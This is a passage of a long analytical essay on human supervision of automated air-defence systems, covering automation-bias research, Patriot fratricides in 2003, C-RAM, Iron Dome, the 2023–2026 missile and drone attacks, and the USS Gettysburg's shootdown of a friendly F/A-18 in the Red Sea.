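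Psychologists have studied the first problem since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. In a study published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step each second, and press a key whenever it jumped two steps. It did this 12 times each half hour. The volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. A Patriot crew's task is harder in that the crew may wait days for a single alarm, real or false, but an alarm on a Patriot screen is much easier to notice than a double jump. The crew's difficulty is keeping enough of the air picture in mind to recognise a false alarm.

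Reliable automation can also make the people supervising it less likely to notice its failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment in which students at a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The students were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82 percent of these when the system's reliability changed every ten minutes, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. Students who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the other tasks were partly to blame for drawing attention away.

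Patriot training before 2003 helps explain how training without surprises builds too much trust. According to Hawley, it consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army assessed crews on whether they followed the procedure. After 1991 the Army had also shortened training and reduced the experience of its crews. The briefing that Government Executive obtained adds that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, so they had lost some of their skill at tracking friendly and enemy aircraft.

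Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it enough, goes further than inattention. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in a 1999 study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always correct, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it 65 percent of the time.

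More recent work suggests that knowledge of AI helps, but that a little may make matters worse. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Crews who have had only a short course may therefore be prone to over-reliance, though a survey of the public is weak evidence about soldiers.

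These experiments cannot show how often a trained crew would have caught the errors of 2003. The students were not soldiers and had no reason to fear a missile. Fear could make a crew check more carefully, but a crew that thinks an anti-radiation missile is aimed at its position also has a strong reason to fire before checking.

Hawley had worked with Patriot for decades and had warned of the disaster he describes. In a 1992 paper, he argued that the Army should be careful with the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training. After the war, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself says only that researchers can predict the kinds of mistake people will make with an automatic system, not when or how often they will make them.

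### A veto of a few seconds

White had less than ten seconds after he saw the launch. In that time, the tactical director would have had to realise that the system had fired, question a track that two batteries had reported, and order an abort. Calfee and Rowe's experts thought an officer needs 5 to 15 seconds on average just to judge one track. The Army board still decided there had been enough evidence to stop the missiles. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the timing supports his view.

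The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which should have been enough, but they had no way to check the computer's classification of the target. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, their IFF query brought no reply, and they had no direct link to anyone with a better view of the airspace, so they could do little except accept the classification or guess. More time would have helped only because the Tornado's flight path was about to change.

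The F/A-18 case also shows how a safeguard can fail because people misunderstand it. Commanders had added a manual step to make somebody think before each shot, but the tactical director took that step thinking it was only a preparation. Aegis has a similar control in its firing key. An officer could make the same mistake by turning the key to green while an automatic rule was active, without knowing that a track already met the rule's conditions.

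Hawley says the Pentagon has long required "positive human control" of such systems without defining it clearly. He found that in practice this often meant little more than having somebody at the console. He argues that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

He wants to keep automatic modes because he thinks a crew that trusts the system too little could be overwhelmed by a large raid of ballistic missiles. Montgomery adds that peacetime service trains people to put human judgement above the machine, while in war their survival may depend on trusting it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust the system, which might have been right for a heavy Iraqi missile attack, but they needed a way to tell whether they were facing one.

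### What better equipment, training and rules can repair

Many of the failures in 2003 could have been remedied without people becoming better at monitoring. The Tornado might have survived if its cockpit had shown the transponder fault, if the classification criteria had been narrower, or if the battery's radios had arrived on time. The British recommendations included checking IFF with every aircraft after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. In the invented month, working IFF removes 38 of the 40 false alarms, slightly more than the good supervisor does, without rejecting any real missiles.

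The board also wanted to give operators more control over what a battery does, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army wrote in its briefing that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." Government Executive took this as advice to operate Patriot manually. The Army may have been referring at least partly to communications, because the British inquiry used "autonomous" for a battery working without a proper link to its headquarters.

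According to Hawley, the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. The Army added further oversight of firing decisions. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees to question the computer's classification of a track. The flight-simulator experiment suggests this should help, since people caught more failures when they had reason to expect them.

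But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had barely lengthened training and had mostly added new material to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, mistakes like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when events did not follow the script. He also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. The Pentagon sets detailed requirements at the start and leaves most testing until the design is nearly complete. By then, there is little time or money to change how the crew and the computer share the work.

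Stricter firing rules worked at once, but they weakened the defence against missiles. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The batteries then needed specific permission for every shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. This did no harm in April 2003, because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The same rule would be far more dangerous in a war like the one in Ukraine, where Patriot crews have faced repeated missile raids since 2023.

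## Defending bases and cities: C-RAM, Iron Dome and the attacks of 2023 to 2026

Most weapons fired at bases and cities are cheaper and less accurate than the missiles the Patriot crews watched for in 2003. Insurgents in Iraq fired mortar shells and short-range rockets at American bases, and Palestinian groups have fired thousands of unguided rockets from Gaza at Israeli towns.

Bullets that miss their target usually fall into the sea when a ship fires them, but on land they may fall on homes, and helicopters and airliners often cross the line of fire. A city also covers far more ground than a ship. But many unguided rockets land in empty fields, so defenders can save ammunition by letting those through.

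### C-RAM: a ship's gun on a trailer

The US Army sent C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) to Iraq in 2005 to protect its bases. The gun is a Phalanx on a trailer with its own generator. C-RAM also includes radars, computers and sirens, and some bases had these but no gun.

The warning radars are separate from the gun. When one detects a mortar shell climbing, a computer fits a curve to the first part of the shell's path and works out where it came from and where it will land. Sirens then sound in the threatened part of the base, and people there have a few seconds to lie down or reach a bunker.

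Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees takes √(2R/g) seconds to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A shell from a mortar 4 kilometres away therefore takes 29 seconds to arrive. If the radar needs 5 seconds to work out its path, 24 seconds remain before impact. The shell comes down at about 200 metres per second, so it takes about 7.5 seconds to cross the gun's effective range.

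During those 24 seconds, soldiers in an operations room had to make sure that no helicopter or other friendly aircraft was in the way. They watched the aircraft around the base and gave or withheld permission to fire, so a human was in the loop even though the gun did its own tracking and aiming. The crew could do part of this job in advance by keeping track of which directions were clear.

C-RAM fires explosive shells that destroy themselves about 2.3 kilometres away if they hit nothing. It does not use the solid tungsten rounds that ships carry, because those stay dangerous until they land. A three-second burst contains about 225 shells. If one in 50 failed to explode, four or five would come down intact.

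The Army credits the guns with more than 375 interceptions and no hits on friendly aircraft. That is a good safety record, but a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many incoming shells the guns fired at and missed.

### Iron Dome: choosing which rockets to ignore

Israel has used Iron Dome against rockets since 2011. A battery has a radar, a control cabin and three or four launchers, each with 20 small guided missiles called Tamir.

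Once an unguided rocket's motor burns out, its path depends only on its speed, its direction and the air. The radar tracks it for a few seconds, and the computer predicts where it will land and checks that point against a map of protected areas. The battery does not fire at a rocket heading for an empty field. If the rocket is heading for a town, the computer works out where a Tamir interceptor could meet it.

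Ignoring air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees at speed v travels a distance of v²/g, so a 1 percent error in the speed changes the forecast distance by 2 percent, or 800 metres for a rocket with a range of 40 kilometres. To protect a round town with a radius of 2 kilometres from such rockets, the battery has to fire at every one that it expects to land within 2.8 kilometres of the centre, an area almost twice the size of the town. If rockets fall evenly over that area, the battery fires about half its interceptors at rockets that would have missed the town. Tracking for longer reduces the error, but the whole flight lasts only about 90 seconds.

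People make some of the most important decisions before an attack: where to put the batteries, which areas to protect and how much margin to allow. During the attack, an officer watches the computer's recommendations and can hold fire, for example to protect an aircraft. Public accounts differ on whether the officer approves each launch or only supervises.

Iron Dome has also fired by mistake. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors in response to machine-gun fire from Gaza, and the Israeli military blamed the system's sensitivity settings. In May 2021 it shot down one of Israel's own Skylark drones.

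Israel usually puts Iron Dome's success rate at 85 percent or higher, but the rate depends on which rockets are counted. The Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets in the fighting of November 2012. It said Iron Dome intercepted 421 of them, while 58 hit built-up areas, 875 fell on open ground and 152 failed at launch. By these figures, Iron Dome stopped 88 percent of the rockets that threatened built-up areas but only 28 percent of all rockets. The first rate is the better measure, because the system is designed not to fire at harmless rockets.

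Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from videos of the 2012 fighting that the true success rate was 10 percent or less. Many interceptors seemed to approach from the side or from behind, which made them unlikely to destroy the warhead. His critics replied that videos filmed from the ground could not reliably show what happened in the air. Armstrong, who built chance into the salvo equations, estimated from records of casualties and damage that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 percent of threatening rockets in 2014. An advantage of his method is that a rocket whose warhead survives an "interception" still shows up in the damage records.

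### The attacks on Israel, 2023 to 2025

The table compares four large attacks. The figures for 2026 come from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM). DefenseScoop reported his early count of launches, and TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles and Drones* quotes his later testimony to Congress about interceptions.

| Attack | Launched | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
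| Hamas on Israel, 7 October 2023 | 5,000 rockets (Hamas); over 3,000 (Israel) | No reliable total | No reliable total |
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles (Israel) | 99 percent (Israel) | "A small number" of missiles (Israel); at least nine (US officials) |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | About 1,000 drones and 550 ballistic missiles (Israel) | 99 percent of drones and 86 percent of missiles (Israel) | 31 missiles hit populated areas (Israel) |
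| Iran on Israel, Gulf states and US bases, from 28 February 2026 | Over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles by 3 March (CENTCOM) | Over 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles in the whole operation (CENTCOM) | Not in CENTCOM's figures |

In the 2023 attack, Iron Dome was probably limited most by its number of loaded launchers. Israel had about ten batteries, which together could fire 600 to 800 interceptors before reloading. If a third of 3,000 rockets threatened built-up areas, the same proportion as in 2012, Israel needed at least 1,000 interceptors. Many of the batteries were also too far away to help. The rockets drove soldiers and residents into shelters while Hamas gunmen crossed the border. Even a perfect defence against the rockets would not have prevented most of the roughly 1,200 deaths, because the gunmen caused them.

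The attack of April 2024 "surprised American and coalition war planners", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025). Even so, the defenders had plenty of time against the drones, which took hours to reach Israel, while the ballistic missiles took only about 12 minutes. Aircraft shot down many of the drones on the way. Some American F-15E crews ran out of missiles, and one tried to hit a drone with its gun.

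Israel's figure of 99 percent combines easy targets with hard ones. If nine ballistic missiles hit, the defence stopped 97 percent of all 320 weapons but at most 92.5 percent of the ballistic missiles. American officials also said that about half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. If only 60 arrived and nine hit, the defence stopped 85 percent of them. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles without the slower weapons, and analysts using satellite images counted around 30 impacts at one Israeli air base.

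The 86 percent interception rate for June 2025 is also hard to interpret. If it covers all 550 ballistic missiles, 77 got through, but if it covers only those that Israel tried to stop, outsiders cannot work out the number. The Telegraph reported that satellite radar data, analysed by researchers at Oregon State University, showed undisclosed hits on five Israeli military bases. Because Israeli censorship restricts reports of such hits, the official count of 31 hits in populated areas does not show how many missiles got through in total.

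Interceptor stocks mattered more in this war because it lasted 12 days. American crews fired around 150 interceptors from THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), a system that hits ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere or just above it. CNN reported that this was about a quarter of the American stock.

### Iran's attacks of 2026 and the stock of interceptors

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the region. The Heritage Foundation estimates, in a report described by Defense One (2026), that American and allied forces used about 1,738 surface-to-air missiles against 565 ballistic and 57 cruise missiles in the first four days, or about 2.8 interceptors per incoming missile.

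This is partly because crews often fire more than one interceptor at a target without waiting to see whether the first one hits. Suppose each interceptor succeeds 80 percent of the time. Two fired together stop 96 percent of missiles. Firing the second only if the first misses also stops 96 percent, but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile instead of two. Against 622 missiles, the total would be about 746 interceptors instead of 1,244.

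The second method works only if there is time for two engagements in a row. If the crew spends that time deciding whether to fire, it has to launch both interceptors together. Automation can therefore save interceptors as well as time, provided the computer does not fire them at false tracks.

The overall size of American munitions stocks is disputed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that President Trump had called American munitions "virtually unlimited", while the Pentagon had not published exact numbers. In September, Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had confirmed a shortage. AlterNet's *Military analysts warn bill 'coming due' after DOD assessments reveal missile depletion* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the United States had fired roughly half its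 THAAD interceptors defending Israel.

The Heritage report goes further, putting American stocks of four main types of interceptor at less than 10 percent of what a long war with China would require. Those stocks may have been well below that requirement before the war, so the figure does not mean the United States has fired 90 percent of its interceptors. TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* points out that the Red Sea fighting, the earlier defence of Israel and aid to Ukraine had already drawn on American supplies.

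The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *The American Military's Center of Gravity* that the United States could have had enough munitions for this war and still face a crisis afterwards, because replacements take four to seven years. That seems fair. A shortage may not show up in the interception rate until the next attack.

The same group criticises manufacturers' claims about these weapons. According to POGO's *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, THAAD hit 12 out of 12 ballistic targets in tests between 2007 and 2015. A perfect score in 12 attempts shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate under test conditions was above 78 percent.

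Some weapons did serious damage despite CENTCOM's impressive interception totals. Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026) reports damage to American bases in eight countries. Iranian strikes on two air bases damaged 15 American aircraft on the ground, including an E-3 early-warning aircraft, according to Military Times' *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026).

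### The drone at Port Shuaiba

The deadliest strike on American soldiers in this period succeeded because nobody detected the drone. It hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 and killed six soldiers. An Army investigation, described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that radar missed the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike.

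The port is about 65 miles (105 kilometres) from Iran. If the drone flew at 50 metres per second, a typical speed for Iran's Shahed drones, it needed at least 35 minutes to arrive and was already in the air when the soldiers heard the all clear. At a height of 100 metres, it would have been above the horizon of a radar antenna 20 metres above the ground for the last 20 minutes. A person would have had ample time to approve a shot, but only if the radar picked the drone out from the background.

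The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, a survivor, alleged in a complaint to Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against drones, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army says all its sites in Kuwait had layered defences. Both statements could be true if the port relied on defences elsewhere, but it would still have lacked dedicated protection.

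### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

About 21 hours after the Port Shuaiba strike, at 07:03 local time on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility.

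The statement did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft, and early rumours were that a ground-based system had fired them. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that the magazine's sources suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was responsible.

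According to The Daily Beast's summary of the Journal's report, *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), the pilot fired three missiles. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge after the drone strike when their radar detected the American jets flying towards them. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible for Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that the account seemed to fit the damage to one of the aircraft but could not be confirmed.

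Public information did not fully explain the misidentification as of 24 September, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three F-15E losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

If the Journal's account is right, a pilot fired at all three jets, so the incident is a poor example of an automatic weapon going wrong. A computer could still have contributed, for example by giving the pilot the wrong identification for the jets, but there is no public finding that it did.

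The Defense Daily opinion article *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* faults allied forces for fighting one battle with several unconnected pictures of the air. But Cooper told Congress that the war had "validated, at full scale and in actual combat" the region's combined air-defence network. A network can relay missile warnings well and still be poor at showing every pilot where friendly aircraft are. The article's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence of what the Kuwaiti pilot and his controllers could see.

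### Cheap drones and automatic guns

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and a Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars. Firing one Patriot at each of the 6,000 drones in CENTCOM's total would have cost about $24 billion. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) puts the cost of all the munitions American forces had used by late June at $22.3 billion, including those they fired at Iran.

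Ukraine had to find cheaper methods earlier. On the night of 7 September 2025, its air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys and said it had stopped 747. Networks of microphones help track drones that fly too low for radar, and crews on trucks shoot at them with machine guns. The German-made Skynex uses a radar-directed 35-millimetre gun whose shells burst into a cloud of metal pellets just in front of the drone.

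Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Typically a pilot steers one towards the target by video, and on some models software takes over for the last part of the chase. The pilot still chooses the target. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret, is more automated and uses software to find, track and aim at drones. United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, has promoted it as needing almost no human involvement.

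The Israeli SMASH rifle sight leaves the decision to shoot to a soldier but automates the timing. The soldier selects a drone and squeezes the trigger, and the rifle fires only when the computer predicts a hit. Israel's Iron Beam, a laser that the military received at the end of 2025, needs no interceptors, so it cannot run out of ammunition during a long raid. But it has to hold its beam on each target for several seconds, and cloud or dust weakens the beam.

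Human approval is easier against drones than against missiles because drones fly more slowly. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 30 seconds to cross the effective range of a gun like Phalanx, so an officer who needs 10 seconds for each approval can make three. If the defenders detect the drones 10 kilometres away, the officer has 200 seconds, enough for 20 approvals.

Drones may be harder to identify than missiles, because friendly forces also fly many drones and few small ones carry IFF. The safest degree of automation also depends on what else is in the air. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in February 2022, so an automatic gun there does not have to distinguish drones from civilian flights. Near a busy Gulf airport, the same gun would need a person or a reliable computer link to tell it when and where not to fire.

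## The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025: ships under repeated attack and the USS Gettysburg shootdown

Warships in the Red Sea faced the same mixture of cheap drones and fast missiles as bases and cities on land. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began firing in October 2023 and kept attacking ships, with pauses, into 2025. The campaign was the longest combat test of Aegis and Phalanx until then.

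### The Carney and the campaign that followed

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones over about ten hours in the northern Red Sea. The weapons were probably heading for Israel, not the ship. That averages about one target every half hour. The targets will not have come that evenly, but the crew still had far more time than the crew in the invented raid, who faced ten missiles at once.

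The Houthis soon turned to attacking ships. On 9 January 2024 they launched 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and an anti-ship ballistic missile, according to US Central Command. Jets from an American carrier, three American destroyers and the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down all 21. Only three were missiles, and the defenders could divide the targets among themselves, so even this attack was probably far from saturating the defence.

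By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in a Navy investigation that Marine Corps Times describes. None of these attempts is publicly known to have hit an American warship. If every attempt carried the same risk, 200 without a hit show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 1.5 percent per attempt. The Navy credits the Carney with 51 engagements in one deployment. At that upper limit of 1.5 percent, a ship that faced 51 attacks would have a slightly better than even chance of being hit at least once.

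The defence also used a lot of ammunition. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface ships, said they had fired about 220 defensive missiles and 160 five-inch gun rounds in the campaign. The guns are much cheaper to fire than the missiles but work only at short range.

### Firing modes and decision times

The Navy has said little about how much its ships left to the computer. Brad Cooper, who then commanded its forces in the region, told CBS News in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an anti-ship ballistic missile. His description implies that a person approved at least some of the shots. The 10 seconds per approval in the invented raid is within the range he gave.

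Galluch, the Aegis training commander, had said that crews activate automatic firing rules only when they expect a fight. Crews in the Red Sea expected one, so some ships may well have had such rules active, but the Navy has not disclosed which settings its ships used.

In one disclosed case, on 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) of the ship. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed the incident but would not say why the ship had not stopped the missile further out with its own missiles. The official denied that the Houthis had become more sophisticated.

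The distance was normal for Phalanx. In the earlier example, the gun opened fire on a 300-metre-per-second missile at 1.94 kilometres, so it could hardly have destroyed one much further away. It was unusual, however, for a missile to get past the longer-range defences. At 300 metres per second, it would have been about six seconds from the ship, so an operator using manual mode would already have had to decide what it was.

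### The Hessen fires at an American drone

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which was protecting merchant ships for the European Union, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. Neither reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The German defence ministry said the crew had asked allied forces about the drone beforehand and none had claimed it. German press reports said the drone was not answering IFF queries.

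The crew had enough time to check whether the drone was friendly. A Reaper cruises at about 90 metres per second, so even flying straight at the ship it would have needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to cover 20 kilometres. The crew did check, but got the wrong answer, apparently because the drone belonged to a different American operation from the ones they asked. An automatic rule based on IFF would have lacked the same information. The drone survived because a radar was broken.

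### The night of 21 to 22 December 2024

The most serious mistake of the campaign came ten months later, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. All four airmen survived. The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier strike group, which included the carrier, its aircraft and its escort ships. The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier, but the cruiser rejoined it only on 18 December.

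News reports date the shootdown to both 21 and 22 December because the investigators used Zulu time, the military name for Greenwich time. Marine Corps Times places the launches between 23:25 and 23:26 Zulu on the 21st. Red Sea local time is three hours ahead, so the launches came between 02:25 and 02:26 on the 22nd, which fits the "early morning hours" in Central Command's first statement, quoted by Janes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the first missile's approach to the jet shortly before 2 a.m. local time, about half an hour too early. The table gives local times and assumes that the times Marine Corps Times gives for earlier events are also in Zulu.

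| Local time | Events |
|---|---|
| About 20:00 | The carrier launches its first strikes on the Houthis. |
| 21:00 to just after 00:00 | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down. |
| During the night | The Houthis respond sooner than the crew expected. The group sends some of the strike jets to defend the ships. |
| Shortly before 02:25 | The jets return to the carrier. The Gettysburg's control room changes watch, and the crew restricts the radar while a helicopter lands. |
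| 02:25 | The Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18. The crew ejects just before the missile hits. |
| 02:26 | The Gettysburg fires at a second F/A-18, and the missile passes just behind it. |
| Until almost 02:30 | The officer on watch for the strike group's commander gives no order to stop firing. |

The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The first jet was an F/A-18 tanker carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and thought the missile was chasing a drone, until it changed course towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then a missile heading for their own jet. They accelerated and kept their hands near the ejection handles. They told investigators that the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and blew up in the water.

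According to Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign*, the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. The Washington Times (2025) also reports that the missile deactivated. These accounts could fit what the airmen saw, because a missile that has just been disabled can still fly past its target without exploding. If the missile was disabled, the abort probably came from the cruiser itself, since the strike group's watch officer had given no order.

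The Houthi threat that night was real. In TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, a US official says the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. If that count is complete, two of the four objects that the strike group took for cruise missiles and fired at were its own jets.

### What the crew's equipment failed to show

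The Gettysburg had several independent ways to recognise a friendly jet, and nearly all of them were working badly.

- **IFF.** Sailors told investigators that old replies stayed on the screen, that replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, did not appear, and that the system failed to match replies with tracks from other ships.
- **Link 16.** Each jet uses this network to broadcast its position and identity automatically. The cruiser had lost the connection repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
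- **Cooperative Engagement Capability.** This combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one track. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote that it was out of action that night and that the ship had not reported the fault.
- **The ship's own radar.** The crew had reduced its coverage to avoid harming the helicopter, and restored it only shortly before the launches.
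- **The early-warning aircraft.** An E-2D Hawkeye was overhead, but its radar also had problems.

Eyer's Station HYPO article, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, appeared ten months before the investigation. It relies on unnamed sources, so its details need more caution than the official findings. He says nobody had told the crew about three faults in the cruiser's command and decision software, which sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and messages from the electronic-warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar signals.

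A shared software fault would explain why so many checks failed together. Suppose each of these three types of message fails to arrive one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand, but if one overloaded part of the software causes them all, that could happen as often as one time in ten. Navy officers later confirmed that the Navy had found the IFF problem on other ships across the fleet.

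In one account of the investigation (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025), the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, or more than once in every four-hour watch. Yet TWZ reports that the sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know IFF was not working.

Not knowing about the IFF fault may have done as much harm as the fault itself. In an invented example, four in five unknown tracks near a carrier are friendly jets and the rest are missiles. If IFF gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and never from a missile, a missing reply lowers the chance that a track is friendly from 80 to 17 percent. If only half of the friendly aircraft reply, the chance falls only to 67 percent. A captain who knows about the fault should therefore still think the track is probably a jet, while one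 who thinks the system works would conclude that it is probably a missile.

The radar restriction may have removed the jet's friendly label as well. According to Eyer, an operator had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the first jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar picked up the jet again, the crew labelled it a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming anti-ship missile.

### Who ordered the shots and who doubted them

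The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information he had. They also found that he had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor picture of what was happening, and that his control-room team could not help him regain a clear one.

Much of the confusion came from the planning of the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg took no part in the planning, and that members of the control-room team did not understand when the jets would leave and return or how the Houthis might respond. Hodges told investigators that he was surprised when the group moved strike jets to air defence, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Later, people on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed,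 which, if true, would have made two unknown objects flying towards the ships alarming.

The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A member of the group's staff complained to investigators that there had been no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

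Eyer says that several people had correctly identified the jet. One was the operator who received the Mode 5 reply. Another operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar signals and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the software. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act. The investigators' public findings do not confirm these stories, but the stories fit the criticism that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up clearly, and persisting, when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

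The strike group's commander could veto the cruiser's shots, but his staff did not use the veto in time. At 02:25 the staff's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had treated as an anti-ship missile. Somebody also called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He had about a minute, which was enough to judge a track and say "hold fire" only if he already suspected a mistake. Expecting that of him is harsh if the staff spent most of that minute finding out what the cruiser had shot at. The failure to stop firing for the next four minutes is much harder to excuse. The investigators also concluded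 that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident altogether.

### What a firing rule would have done

As on any Aegis ship, the Gettysburg's crew could have let the system fire automatically under a doctrine statement. Under the invented rule in the Aegis section, the system fires only at low, fast tracks that will pass close to the ship and have neither a friendly label nor an IFF reply.

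Public accounts do not give the jets' speed or height. In the Navy's standard night procedure, a returning jet descends at 250 knots (about 130 metres per second), levels off at 1,200 feet (370 metres) and then slows further. The table assumes the jets were following this procedure.

| Question | What happened on the Gettysburg | What the invented rule would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Was the track fast enough for a missile? | The crew took the jets for cruise missiles | Held fire, because 130 m/s is below the rule's minimum of 200 |
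| Was it low enough? | The crew took the jets for cruise missiles | Held fire, because 370 m is above the rule's limit of 100 |
| Would it pass close to the ship? | The jets were flying to the carrier | Held fire only if the cruiser was more than 2 km from their path |
| Did it have a friendly label? | The crew had labelled the jets "unknown" | Given no protection |
| Did IFF show it was friendly? | No reply reached the captain | Given no protection |
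| Were jets due back? | People on the cruiser thought all had landed | Ignored the question |
| Did anyone object? | The crew ignored or did not hear the calls to stop | Ignored them unless somebody changed the label or stopped the shot |
| What about the third aircraft? | The crew targeted it but did not fire | Fired if it met every condition |

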